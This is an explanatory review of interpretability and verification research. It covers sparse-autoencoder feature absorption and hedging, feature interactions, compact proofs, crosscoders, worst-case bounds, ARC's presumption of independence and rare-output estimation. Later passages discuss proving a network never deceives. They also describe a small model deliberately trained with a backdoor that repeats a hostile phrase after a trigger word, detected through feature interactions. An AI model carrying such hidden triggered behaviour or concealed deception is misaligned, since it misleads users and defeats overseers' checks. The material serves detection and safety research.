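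They found the same thing in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, which they tested on the first letters of words. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't respond to "short". A latent specific to "short" responded instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

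Every SAE tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for anyone who wants a latent to flag every case of something like deception. The latent may look right in all the examples where it is active but fail to activate in cases that nobody thought to check.

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. In one of their examples, there is a single latent for two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with the second in 10 per cent. If the latent's direction tilts from the first feature towards the second by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

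0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

This is 0.10 when the latent matches the first feature exactly and reaches its minimum of 0.07 when the latent is tilted by about 17 degrees. Training therefore produces a blend of the two features, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first one exactly. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the blend only when the features had a mild positive correlation and the second sometimes occurred without the first.

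One experiment measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old directions moved along the new ones. Hedging was much lower in wide SAEs than in narrow ones, but it did not reach zero at any width from 128 to 65,536 latents, so no choice of width avoids both problems.

### Larger tests of co-occurrence

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and weak correlations exist throughout. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained on the correct labels. Stronger correlations let the SAEs explain more of the variance but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected if they were blending features.

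The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, which makes hedging likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for real models are probably too narrow as well. But correlation can't fully explain the poor recovery, since Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAE designs also failed on independent features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a threshold for its training method, which recovers all n features only if a measure of their co-occurrence stays below 1/√n. With 10,000 features, the limit would be 0.01.

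SAEs for image models also assume that a feature's activations in different parts of a picture are independent. An image model divides a picture into patches and gives each one its own activation vector, and the SAE's loss adds up a separate term for each patch. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches would therefore leave the loss unchanged. In DINOv2, an image model, they found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation vector better than random patches from the same picture do.

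They added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches and left a separate component free to represent local detail. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The synthetic data had the spatial structure that the method assumes, so the results on DINOv2 are better evidence. On DINOv2, the latents matched concepts and regions of the picture more closely, although the reconstructions lost some fine detail.

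### Independence as a first approximation

Defenders of feature-by-feature analysis can reply that independence doesn't have to hold exactly. Researchers can assume it, see where it fails, and correct for that. Michaud and colleagues take the first step in their model of how SAEs divide latents among features, assuming that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that the total loss is the sum of the features' losses. They admit that absorption violates this, but make the assumption anyway "for the sake of expedience".

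Some corrections work well. In the hedging experiments, an SAE with one latent per feature learned the right directions despite ordinary correlation, so widening an SAE is sometimes enough. Trees of latents handle hierarchies, and the Ising links in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* show which latents depend directly on one another. The definition of an irreducible feature by Engels and colleagues also helps by putting dependent coordinates, such as the two axes of the weekday circle, into one feature. The presumption of independence is a more formal version of the same reply, which treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason why they are not.

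The strength of the reply depends on how many corrections are needed and whether anyone can find them. If only one pair in a thousand among 25,000 latents needed a correction, there would still be about 312,000 corrections. Checking pairs can also miss dependence among three or more features. Suppose features a and b are each turned on or off by independent fair coin tosses, and c is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair is statistically independent, but any two features determine the third.

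The hardest failures to find are interactions between features that never occur together in the data, as with the neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Ordinary inputs don't reveal these interactions, so a researcher has to activate both features artificially or calculate the interaction from the weights.

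## Checking a network one feature at a time

Researchers cannot test a large network on every possible input, yet many safety questions are about inputs that nobody has tried. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested that a complete list of a model's features would be the most promising tool for gaining confidence that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. With such a list, a researcher could make statements about everything the network computes, and might also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

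A partial list of features isn't enough to support a claim about safety. Features that occur together may interfere little, so a researcher could study one narrow kind of text as if there were no superposition. But a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

Bricken and colleagues (2023) saw no way to search the space of activations without decomposing it into features, and they set three conditions for a useful decomposition. People must be able to interpret when each feature is active, they must be able to interpret how changing it affects later layers, and the features together must account for a good part of what the layer does. The first two conditions concern one feature at a time, so only the third could reveal that features interact. But the third is an average over ordinary text, so a rare interaction would hardly affect it.

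### Twenty features and a million combinations

Suppose a layer has 20 features, each on or off. They have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. If the features don't interact, 21 checks are enough, one for each feature alone and one with everything off as a baseline. If they interact only in pairs, another 190 checks cover the pairs.

The gain is much greater for real dictionaries. A dictionary with 1,536 latents, of which 20 are active at a time, has about 2 × 10^45 possible sets of active latents, but only 1,536 single latents and 1,178,880 pairs.

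The trouble is that a network can compute things that no small check reveals. Take a neuron that computes

ReLU(a + b + c − 2),

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. With one feature on, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. With two on, the sum is 0 and the output is still 0. Only when all three are on does the neuron output 1. Someone who checked every feature and every pair would conclude that the neuron does nothing.

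The same construction works for any number of features. The neuron

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1))

is silent on every combination of fewer than k features and outputs 1 when all k are on. With k = 20, it is silent on 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 combinations. So a plan that stops at combinations of a given size will always miss some possible neuron that needs one more feature. Random testing doesn't help much either. If each feature is on for 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, the three-feature neuron fires once in a thousand inputs and a ten-feature neuron once in ten billion.

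To see what small checks take for granted, write F(S) for the network's response when exactly the features in the set S are on. Any such response is a sum of interaction terms, one for each subset T of S:

F(S) = Σ I(T).

The term for the empty set is the baseline F(0). For a single feature it is I(a) = F(a) − F(0), and for a pair it is

I(a, b) = F(a, b) − F(a) − F(b) + F(0).

The term for a larger set of features is likewise whatever the terms for its smaller subsets don't account for. Checking features one at a time is enough if every term for two or more features is zero, which is the non-interaction condition of the previous section, and adding pairwise checks is enough if every term for three or more is zero. For example, the neuron ReLU(a + b + c − 1) outputs 0 when one feature is on and 1 when two are on, so the single and pairwise terms add up to 3 when all three are on. The actual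 output is 2, so the three-way term is −1.

Even if each neglected term is tiny, together they could add up to a large error, because twenty features have 1,048,365 terms for sets of three or more. Real features also vary in strength, so a single check has to cover a range of values. At strength 3, feature a would make the first neuron fire on its own.

These failures all arise when a researcher treats the network as a black box. A researcher who can read the weights of ReLU(a + b + c − 2) can add up the largest possible inputs, 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and see that the neuron can fire. For a neuron with 20 features, this takes 20 additions instead of a million tests. It works because the researcher knows how the parts combine.

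### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to measure how well someone understands a network. Their method uses a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. They prove once, for all possible weights, that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The argument about the program is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

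A verifier that always returns 0 is valid and very fast, but useless. One that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation of the network should let a verifier reach a bound close to the true accuracy with far less computation. A bound no better than 0 is called vacuous.

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Each transformer had a single attention head and nothing else between its input and output layers. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

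The networks all worked in much the same way. The attention head gave each number a weight, which grew by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in value, and copied the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominated. The order of the numbers hardly mattered, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order changed accuracy by at most 0.01 points.

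The researchers turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. One of them replaces each list with triples made up of the largest number, the last number, and one other. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. Roughly speaking, if the network is right on every simplified list built from such triples, it is right on the full list too. The number of cases to check then grows only in proportion to the length of the list. There are about 10^36 possible lists of 20 numbers, so this would soon avoid an enormous amount of work.

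This is the kind of reduction in work hoped for in the 2022 and 2023 arguments. Small checks cover all the large combinations, but only because of a theorem about how this type of network combines its inputs.

Shorter proofs check only pairs of variables, and treating the parts separately can loosen the bound. Suppose the network's margin of safety is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking all three variables together would take too much computation. The verifier can instead add the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g. If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 63, the true sum is always 0, but the separate minimums add to −63 because the first uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 63. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the average of g over z into f. In the example, both parts then become 0 and the bound is exact.

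| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.92% | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) |
| Check triples | 95.3% | 2^25 (about 34 million) |
| Check pairs, moving the averages | 70.2% | 2^21 (about 2 million) |
| Check pairs, without moving the averages | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention matrix | 67.5% | 2^22 (about 4 million) |
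| Check pairs, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2^21 |

Checking triples saves a lot of work relative to the guaranteed accuracy it gives up. Going from triples to pairs saves much less and lowers guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. At this size, the last two strategies take at least as much work as the plain pairwise one.

Across 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer aspects of the network unexplained. The bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. For instance, in the pairwise proofs that simplify the attention matrix to a single pattern, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when that pattern accounted for more of the matrix. Simplifying each of the matrices behind the pattern separately gave a vacuous bound, because the possible errors compounded.

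Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves about 790,000 lists on which the proof can't rule out a wrong answer. That is fine for measuring understanding, but far from the guarantee Elhage and colleagues wanted, that a network never does something. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs didn't lead to any new kind of insight into the networks.

### Proofs for networks with ReLU neurons

Most transformers also contain MLP layers, blocks of neurons with ReLU or a similar function, where features can combine much as they do in the three-feature neuron. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave a proof for one such layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their transformers add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had shown that networks like these represent numbers as angles, but treated the MLP layer as a black box and checked it by running every input.

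For two numbers a and b, the network must give the highest score to the answer c that equals a + b. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons do this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. The number k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and the right-hand side is largest when c = a + b. Each neuron has its own angle φ and supplies one rectangle under the curve. (The network's real score also contains a factor that depends on a − b.)

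The explanation makes the whole layer quick to check, even though no single neuron computes the answer and studying neurons one by one would not reveal it. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so each rectangle's error has a limit that depends on its width, and a single pass through the neurons adds up these limits. For one network's four frequencies, this gave upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the gap arises because neighbouring rectangles' errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to use that without a lot of computation. The bounds apply to this one layer's calculation, not to the network's accuracy.

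They trained 150 more networks from different random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The explanation fitted 82 per cent of the cases they then examined within those 100 networks. The median bound in these cases was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a bound that ignores the integral.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained bounds on accuracy itself. They trained 100 networks, each with one layer of ReLU neurons, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues' verifier builds an idealised network that follows their own explanation exactly. Because this network is so symmetrical, a single run checks it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The verifier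 then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the idealised network's margin on an input is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right on that input.

A wrong explanation can lower the accuracy the verifier guarantees, but it can't make the guarantee false. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of them, and inspection showed that many of those departed from the explanation. The researchers also wrote a verifier based on one of the older explanations, which guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for every network.

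A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one may only mean that someone wrote a clumsy verifier for a sound idea. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility about their own treatment of the older explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs promising. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement networks, so this isn't quite an outside opinion.

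In all three studies, people had to understand a tiny network thoroughly and then write a verifier by hand. The input sets were also small enough to check completely, so nobody needed the proofs to know the accuracy.

### A proposal for automatic proofs

A crosscoder might remove the need to write each proof by hand. An SAE describes the activations of one layer, while a crosscoder takes activations from many layers at once and produces one list of strengths u for all of them. It then rebuilds every layer from that list, using a separate set of directions for each:

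u = σ(W¹a¹ + W²a² + … + b), aˡ ≈ Dˡu.

Here aˡ is the activation vector at layer l, W and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b is a constant vector, and σ is a function that keeps only the strongest latents. Because every layer uses the same list of latents, a verifier can check whether each layer maps the previous layer's reconstructed activations to its own reconstructed activations.

In 2025 this was only a proposal. It relied on what its proponents called the linear interaction assumption, that the nonlinear steps in a network act on each feature more or less separately. For a ReLU neuron this means

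ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + …) ≈ ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + …,

where each x is one feature's contribution to the neuron's input. The assumption is a form of non-interaction, so it can fail even if a crosscoder rebuilds every layer perfectly. In a prompt such as "The first letter of January is", a crosscoder may show that "J" appears after "is", but not how the network looked up the month and extracted its first letter.

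If the assumption holds, checking the layers takes about n² runs of the network for a crosscoder with n latents, however large the data set is, plus a smaller computation for each word of the data. The alternative is to run the network on every word. With 1,536 latents, n² is about 2.4 million, far fewer runs than a normal text collection would require. With a million latents, it is 10^12, ten times as many runs as 100 billion words would require. For large dictionaries, then, the pairwise method would be useful only for saving time on extremely large data sets or for making claims about combinations that the data don't contain.

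One way to keep the assumption is to give each important combination of features its own latent. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues argue in *PolySAE* that ordinary SAEs already have to do this. Because an SAE can only add features, it needs a separate latent for "Starbucks" to distinguish it from "star" and "coffee" happening to occur together. That latent is easy to check alone, but a dictionary with a latent for every important combination could be as long as the list of combinations that the decomposition was meant to avoid.

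### Scoring interactions

The proposal also included scores for how badly each pair of features violates the assumption. For a ReLU neuron, suppose that one unit of feature i changes the neuron's input by cᵢ and one unit of feature j by cⱼ, where cⱼ is the smaller in size. If their strengths are uᵢ and uⱼ, the score is the average over the data of

(uⱼ/uᵢ) × |cⱼ/cᵢ|.

For example, if cᵢ = 2, cⱼ = 0.5, uᵢ = 1 and uⱼ = 2, the score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The second feature changes the neuron's input by half as much as the first.

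The score would flag the neuron that the pairwise checks missed. In ReLU(a + b + c − 2), all three features affect the input equally, so every pair scores 1 whenever both features are active at equal strength. However, ReLU(a + b + c) gets the same scores, even though its features just add up when their strengths are positive. The formula leaves out the constant, −2 or 0, which determines whether the features interact here. So a high score marks a place where features could interact, but in many of these places they won't.

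For attention, the score concerns a feature at the position that is looking for information (the query) and a feature at the position that may supply it (the key). The raw attention between two positions is a sum with one term for every such pair of features,

Σ uᵢ vⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where u and v are the strengths at the two positions and cᵢⱼ is a fixed number calculated from the weights. Two features interact to the extent that their cᵢⱼ differs from the average. Pairwise checks really are enough at this step, because a table of the cᵢⱼ gives the raw attention for any combination of features. The next operation spoils this. It converts the raw values for all positions into weights that add up to 1, so each weight depends on every position. The proposal's simplifying hypothesis was that a head behaves as if only its strongest feature were present.

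The fixed numbers come from the weights, so they can reveal pairs of features that interact strongly but rarely occur together. The proposal suggests using such pairs to construct inputs that make a network fail.

### What the test found

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) carries out part of this plan on a small language model that writes children's stories. It sets out the whole proof as a chain of inequalities. If ε is the error limit at one layer, then

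error at the next layer ≤ K × ε + transition error,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch distances. The transition error has two parts. One is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature's strength, so a verifier could calculate them in advance. The other is the interaction error, which is everything that the single features don't explain.

To calculate the interaction error in an MLP layer, the researchers kept only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counted the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, this dominant feature made up only about 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. By this test, the linear interaction assumption fails badly, at least for the features that ordinary crosscoders find.

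The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 per cent with about 20 per cent more error. They also kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in one middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The descriptions of individual latents remained about as accurate as before.

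Features depend partly on how we look for them, and training can find a dictionary with much less interaction. The 63 per cent figure needs some caution, though, because the dominant feature can change with every word, and identifying it each time would make a proof long. The features also explained much less in the last layer, where the complete set recovered only 13 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's performance.

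The penalty works poorly on some networks. In a network that does modular addition, reconstruction got much worse once the dominant share passed 60 per cent. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine.

The researchers compared their measure with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which calculates I(a, b) many times, with different sets of other features switched on, and takes a weighted average. For ReLU(a + b + c − 2), the interaction of a and b is 0 without c and 1 with it, and the index for the pair is 1/3. The three pairs together account for the neuron's output of 1, so the index detects interactions that are missed when each pair is checked in isolation. But if 20 features are active, each pair has 262,144 possible sets of other features, so the researchers had to sample them. The results broadly agreed with their own measure, which needs computation only in proportion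 to the number of features.

They also trained a version of the model with a hidden behaviour: it repeated a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The trigger and some words in the phrase showed much stronger interactions than ordinary words, although the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. This is promising for detecting hidden behaviour, but the evidence comes from one small model with a very crude trigger.

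Much of the proposal remains untested. The researchers have only partly treated attention, where a few pairs of features seem to matter far more than the rest, and they haven't analysed layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers. Crosscoders may also be less suitable for the proposal than the researchers assumed. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent in a standard crosscoder, even though the latent's directions are spread evenly over all the layers. If so, a proof meant to follow one feature through the whole network would often follow a feature of only one or two layers.

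### Features and behaviours

Even a perfect list of features, with no interactions missing, would not show what a network does. Elhage and colleagues raised this objection themselves in a footnote. A complete list would make it easy to show that a network has no feature for deceptive behaviour, but they wrote that this "isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts. For example, a model probably needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam or write a novel with a liar in it.

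They suggested more careful claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. Such claims might well be useful, but they concern the connections between features, which checking features one at a time leaves out. Showing that a deception feature never affects a decision requires ruling out every combination of features in which it might.

Failing to find a harmful feature doesn't show that a network is safe either. A network could write a fraudulent email using features for an urgent tone, a bank's name and a request for a password, all of which also occur in honest messages. If it combines them as in ReLU(a + b + c − 2), checking each feature separately would reveal nothing wrong.

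Compact proofs avoid this problem by bounding what the network outputs, regardless of how its features are labeled. However, they need a rule that scores each output automatically. The rule is obvious when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but a rule for deception would be very hard to write.

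## Worst-case bounds and presumed independence

Nobody can examine every interaction among thousands of features, so any claim about a whole network needs a rule for handling the rest. A researcher can assume the worst about the unexamined interactions and prove that the network behaves well even then. Or the researcher can presume that they are unrelated, estimate what the network does, and revise the estimate when someone finds a relation.

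### Interval arithmetic

The simplest worst-case method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that must contain it. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps them. ReLU acts on each end separately. Starting from the ranges of the inputs, these rules give a range for every neuron and for the output. This takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and the true output must lie within the final range.

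This method is weak because the ranges of two quantities contain no information about how the quantities vary together. For example, if x is any number between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But x lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so adding the ranges only bounds x − x between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but useless, and the rules give the same bound for x − y when y is an unrelated number between 0 and 1.

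Neurons in the same network depend on the same inputs, so this happens all the time. Take two neurons with values p and q, each between −1 and 1, and a layer that computes (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Applying the layer again gives back exactly p and q, but interval arithmetic puts them between −2 and 2. Each further pair of layers doubles the ranges, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. We could avoid the problem here by multiplying the matrices together first, but that doesn't work when there is a ReLU between the layers.

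### One neuron at a time, or several

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on its inputs. If a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −2 and 2, the points (z, ReLU(z)) form a bent line. The smallest convex region that contains this line is a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). A verifier can replace every neuron's bent line with such a triangle and then find the largest output compatible with all the triangles, which is a standard optimisation problem. Replacing an exact shape with a larger, simpler one is called a relaxation.

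Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), where x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic allows each ReLU to reach 2, so its limit is 4. In the triangle, a neuron's output is at most half its input plus 1, so the sum is at most

(x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2,

which is at most 3. That is better than 4 but still wrong, because no single input puts both neurons at the tops of their triangles.

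Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much this loss matters in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that many published verifiers are either versions of the triangle method or looser than it, and then calculated the best bounds that any method of this kind could give. The calculations used more than 22 years of processor time on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The best possible bounds were not much better than those of existing fast methods, and they left a large gap between what the verifiers could prove and what the strongest attacks could break. No verifier that gives each neuron its own separate triangle can close that gap.

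Multi-neuron methods avoid the barrier by finding one convex region for several neurons together. In the example, a joint region for both ReLUs gives exactly 2. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples, so verifiers pick a limited number of small groups and treat them separately, which still ignores dependencies between groups. Treating the whole layer as one group would be exact, but the layer may have as many as 2^512 patterns of active and inactive neurons.

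### How errors build up in a proof

Compact proofs lose accuracy in the same way when they treat parts of a network separately. This is the main argument of Jacob Hilton's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on mathematical methods for checking AI systems. Hilton argues that most interactions in a network are incidental to what it does, but a proof must still bound every one of them. This is why the guaranteed accuracy for the largest-of-four networks fell so steeply as the proofs got shorter.

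Hilton's example is a neuron in an image network that detects curves and passes its signal to another curve detector in a later layer. To prove that the second neuron responds whenever the first does, we would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers who trace such connections by hand assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one.

Worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. If a proof uses only the fact that each layer can at most double a difference, its bound must allow for doubling at every layer, so an error of 0.01 in the first layer gives a bound of about 10 after ten layers.

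Within a layer, the errors add up. Suppose 10,000 unexamined interactions can each change an output by 0.01, up or down. A proof must allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total error of 100. If their directions are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 1, which is 0.01 times the square root of 10,000. A network with a safety margin of 10 fails the worst-case test but easily passes if the errors are independent. Its safety depends on whether something lines the errors up, and we usually can't prove that nothing does. Hilton compares this to proving that the digits of π are evenly distributed. Mathematicians expect this because they know of no reason for one digit to be more common than another, but that doesn't prove it.

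### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose to make that kind of expectation precise. If nobody knows how two events A and B are related, estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revise the estimate if someone points out a relation. The corresponding rule for quantities is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

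A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so if we presume independence, the chance that a random whole number is divisible by both is 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. The true chance is 1/12, because the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12. The estimate is too low because divisibility by 4 and divisibility by 6 both imply that the number is even. Once we notice this, we can presume independence among the even numbers only. Half of them are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which gives 1/6 of the even numbers, or exactly 1/12 of all numbers.

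Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 were prime independently, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Known corrections, mainly that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, raise this estimate by about 30 per cent. The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, since one number in each such pair is even and 2 is the only even prime.

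Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which the mistake is much harder to see. The presumption implies that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Like any estimate that relies on the presumption, the original one accounted for chance but not for structure that nobody had noticed.

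### Covariances and cumulants

The general way to correct the presumption for two quantities is to add their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together:

average of XY = (average of X)(average of Y) + Cov(X, Y).

For divisibility by 4 and 6, the covariance is 1/24, exactly the missing amount. Accounting for covariance also corrects the estimate for x − x, where interval arithmetic failed. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance (the covariance of x with itself) is 1/12. Presuming that the two terms of x − x are independent gives the correct average, 0, but the wrong variance, 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The full rule subtracts twice the covariance, which gives the correct variance of 0.

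Covariances describe only pairs, but some relations involve three or more quantities. In the earlier example, coin tosses set features a and b, and c is on when exactly one of them is. All the covariances are zero, so including them leaves the estimated chance that all three are on at 1/8, the product of the averages, but the true chance is 0. The difference, −1/8, is the third cumulant of a, b and c, which is what remains of the average of their product after subtracting the contributions of the averages and covariances. Fourth and higher cumulants are defined similarly for larger groups.

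Christiano and colleagues use these numbers in a method called cumulant propagation. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, calculates the cumulants at each step from those at the step before, and treats every cumulant beyond a chosen order as zero. Stopping at covariances means assuming that all the values are jointly normal.

If we track only some covariances and set the rest to zero, we may get a set of covariances that no random variables can have. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z are both 0.9, and we haven't calculated the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero makes the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't have a negative mean. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the mean 0.42. Christiano and colleagues had no efficient way to fix this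 problem for higher cumulants. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimation method should have, such as respecting proofs, and knew of no method that had them all.

### Counting surprise

Without a proof, we need another way to judge whether an explanation is good enough. In a post, Hilton suggests measuring, in bits, how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation, then adding the surprise of the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices it contains. Hilton calls this surprise accounting and demonstrates it on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates.

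The circuit has eight inputs, each true or false, so there are 256 possible combinations. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for every combination.

Without an explanation, we treat the 256 outputs as independent fair coin tosses, so finding that all of them are true carries 256 bits of surprise.

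The first observation is that the final gate is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs, so each true output now has only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. This observation takes 1 bit to state.

The second clue is the position of the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs at the input layer, exactly one connection has a NOT. In later layers, either both partners have a NOT or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to output different values. If we presume that the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between partners starts at −1 and shrinks by half with every layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The final gate then outputs true with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. This is the earlier covariance correction applied to a circuit. The pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and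 takes 15 bits to specify.

Finally, every AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and every OR gate with an AND gate. We can now see that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". The OR of anything with its own negation is always true. The seven pairs of gates account for 7 bits, and the outputs have no remaining surprise.

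| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits left in the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The final OR and all the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second clue hardly lowers the total, since describing it takes almost as many bits as it saves, and it becomes useful only with the third. A search that kept a clue only if it clearly reduced the total might stop at 107 bits and never find the full explanation. Hilton built the circuit by copying and negating a random half, so we know that 23 bits is probably the best possible. We have no such assurance for a trained network. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it needn't be. For a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation may be to treat the output as random.

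### Estimating a network's accuracy

ARC tried the approach on the model that Gross and colleagues used for their compact proofs. Its estimate follows roughly the same reasoning as the proof that checks triples, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to Hilton, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, as we would expect if most of the errors cancel. However, the estimate guarantees nothing, and the researchers could confirm that it was close only because the set of inputs was small.

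### Rare outputs

Estimates would be most useful for events too rare to show up in tests, since seeing an event with probability p takes about 1/p random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which understanding a program's structure greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas seeing a catastrophe would take around 10^18. Multiplying the three estimates to get the probability of a catastrophe relies on the conditions being independent.

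The first tests on trained models were less favourable to methods that use the network's internals. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, describes attempts to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in small transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internal activations beat plain sampling, but black-box methods did better still.

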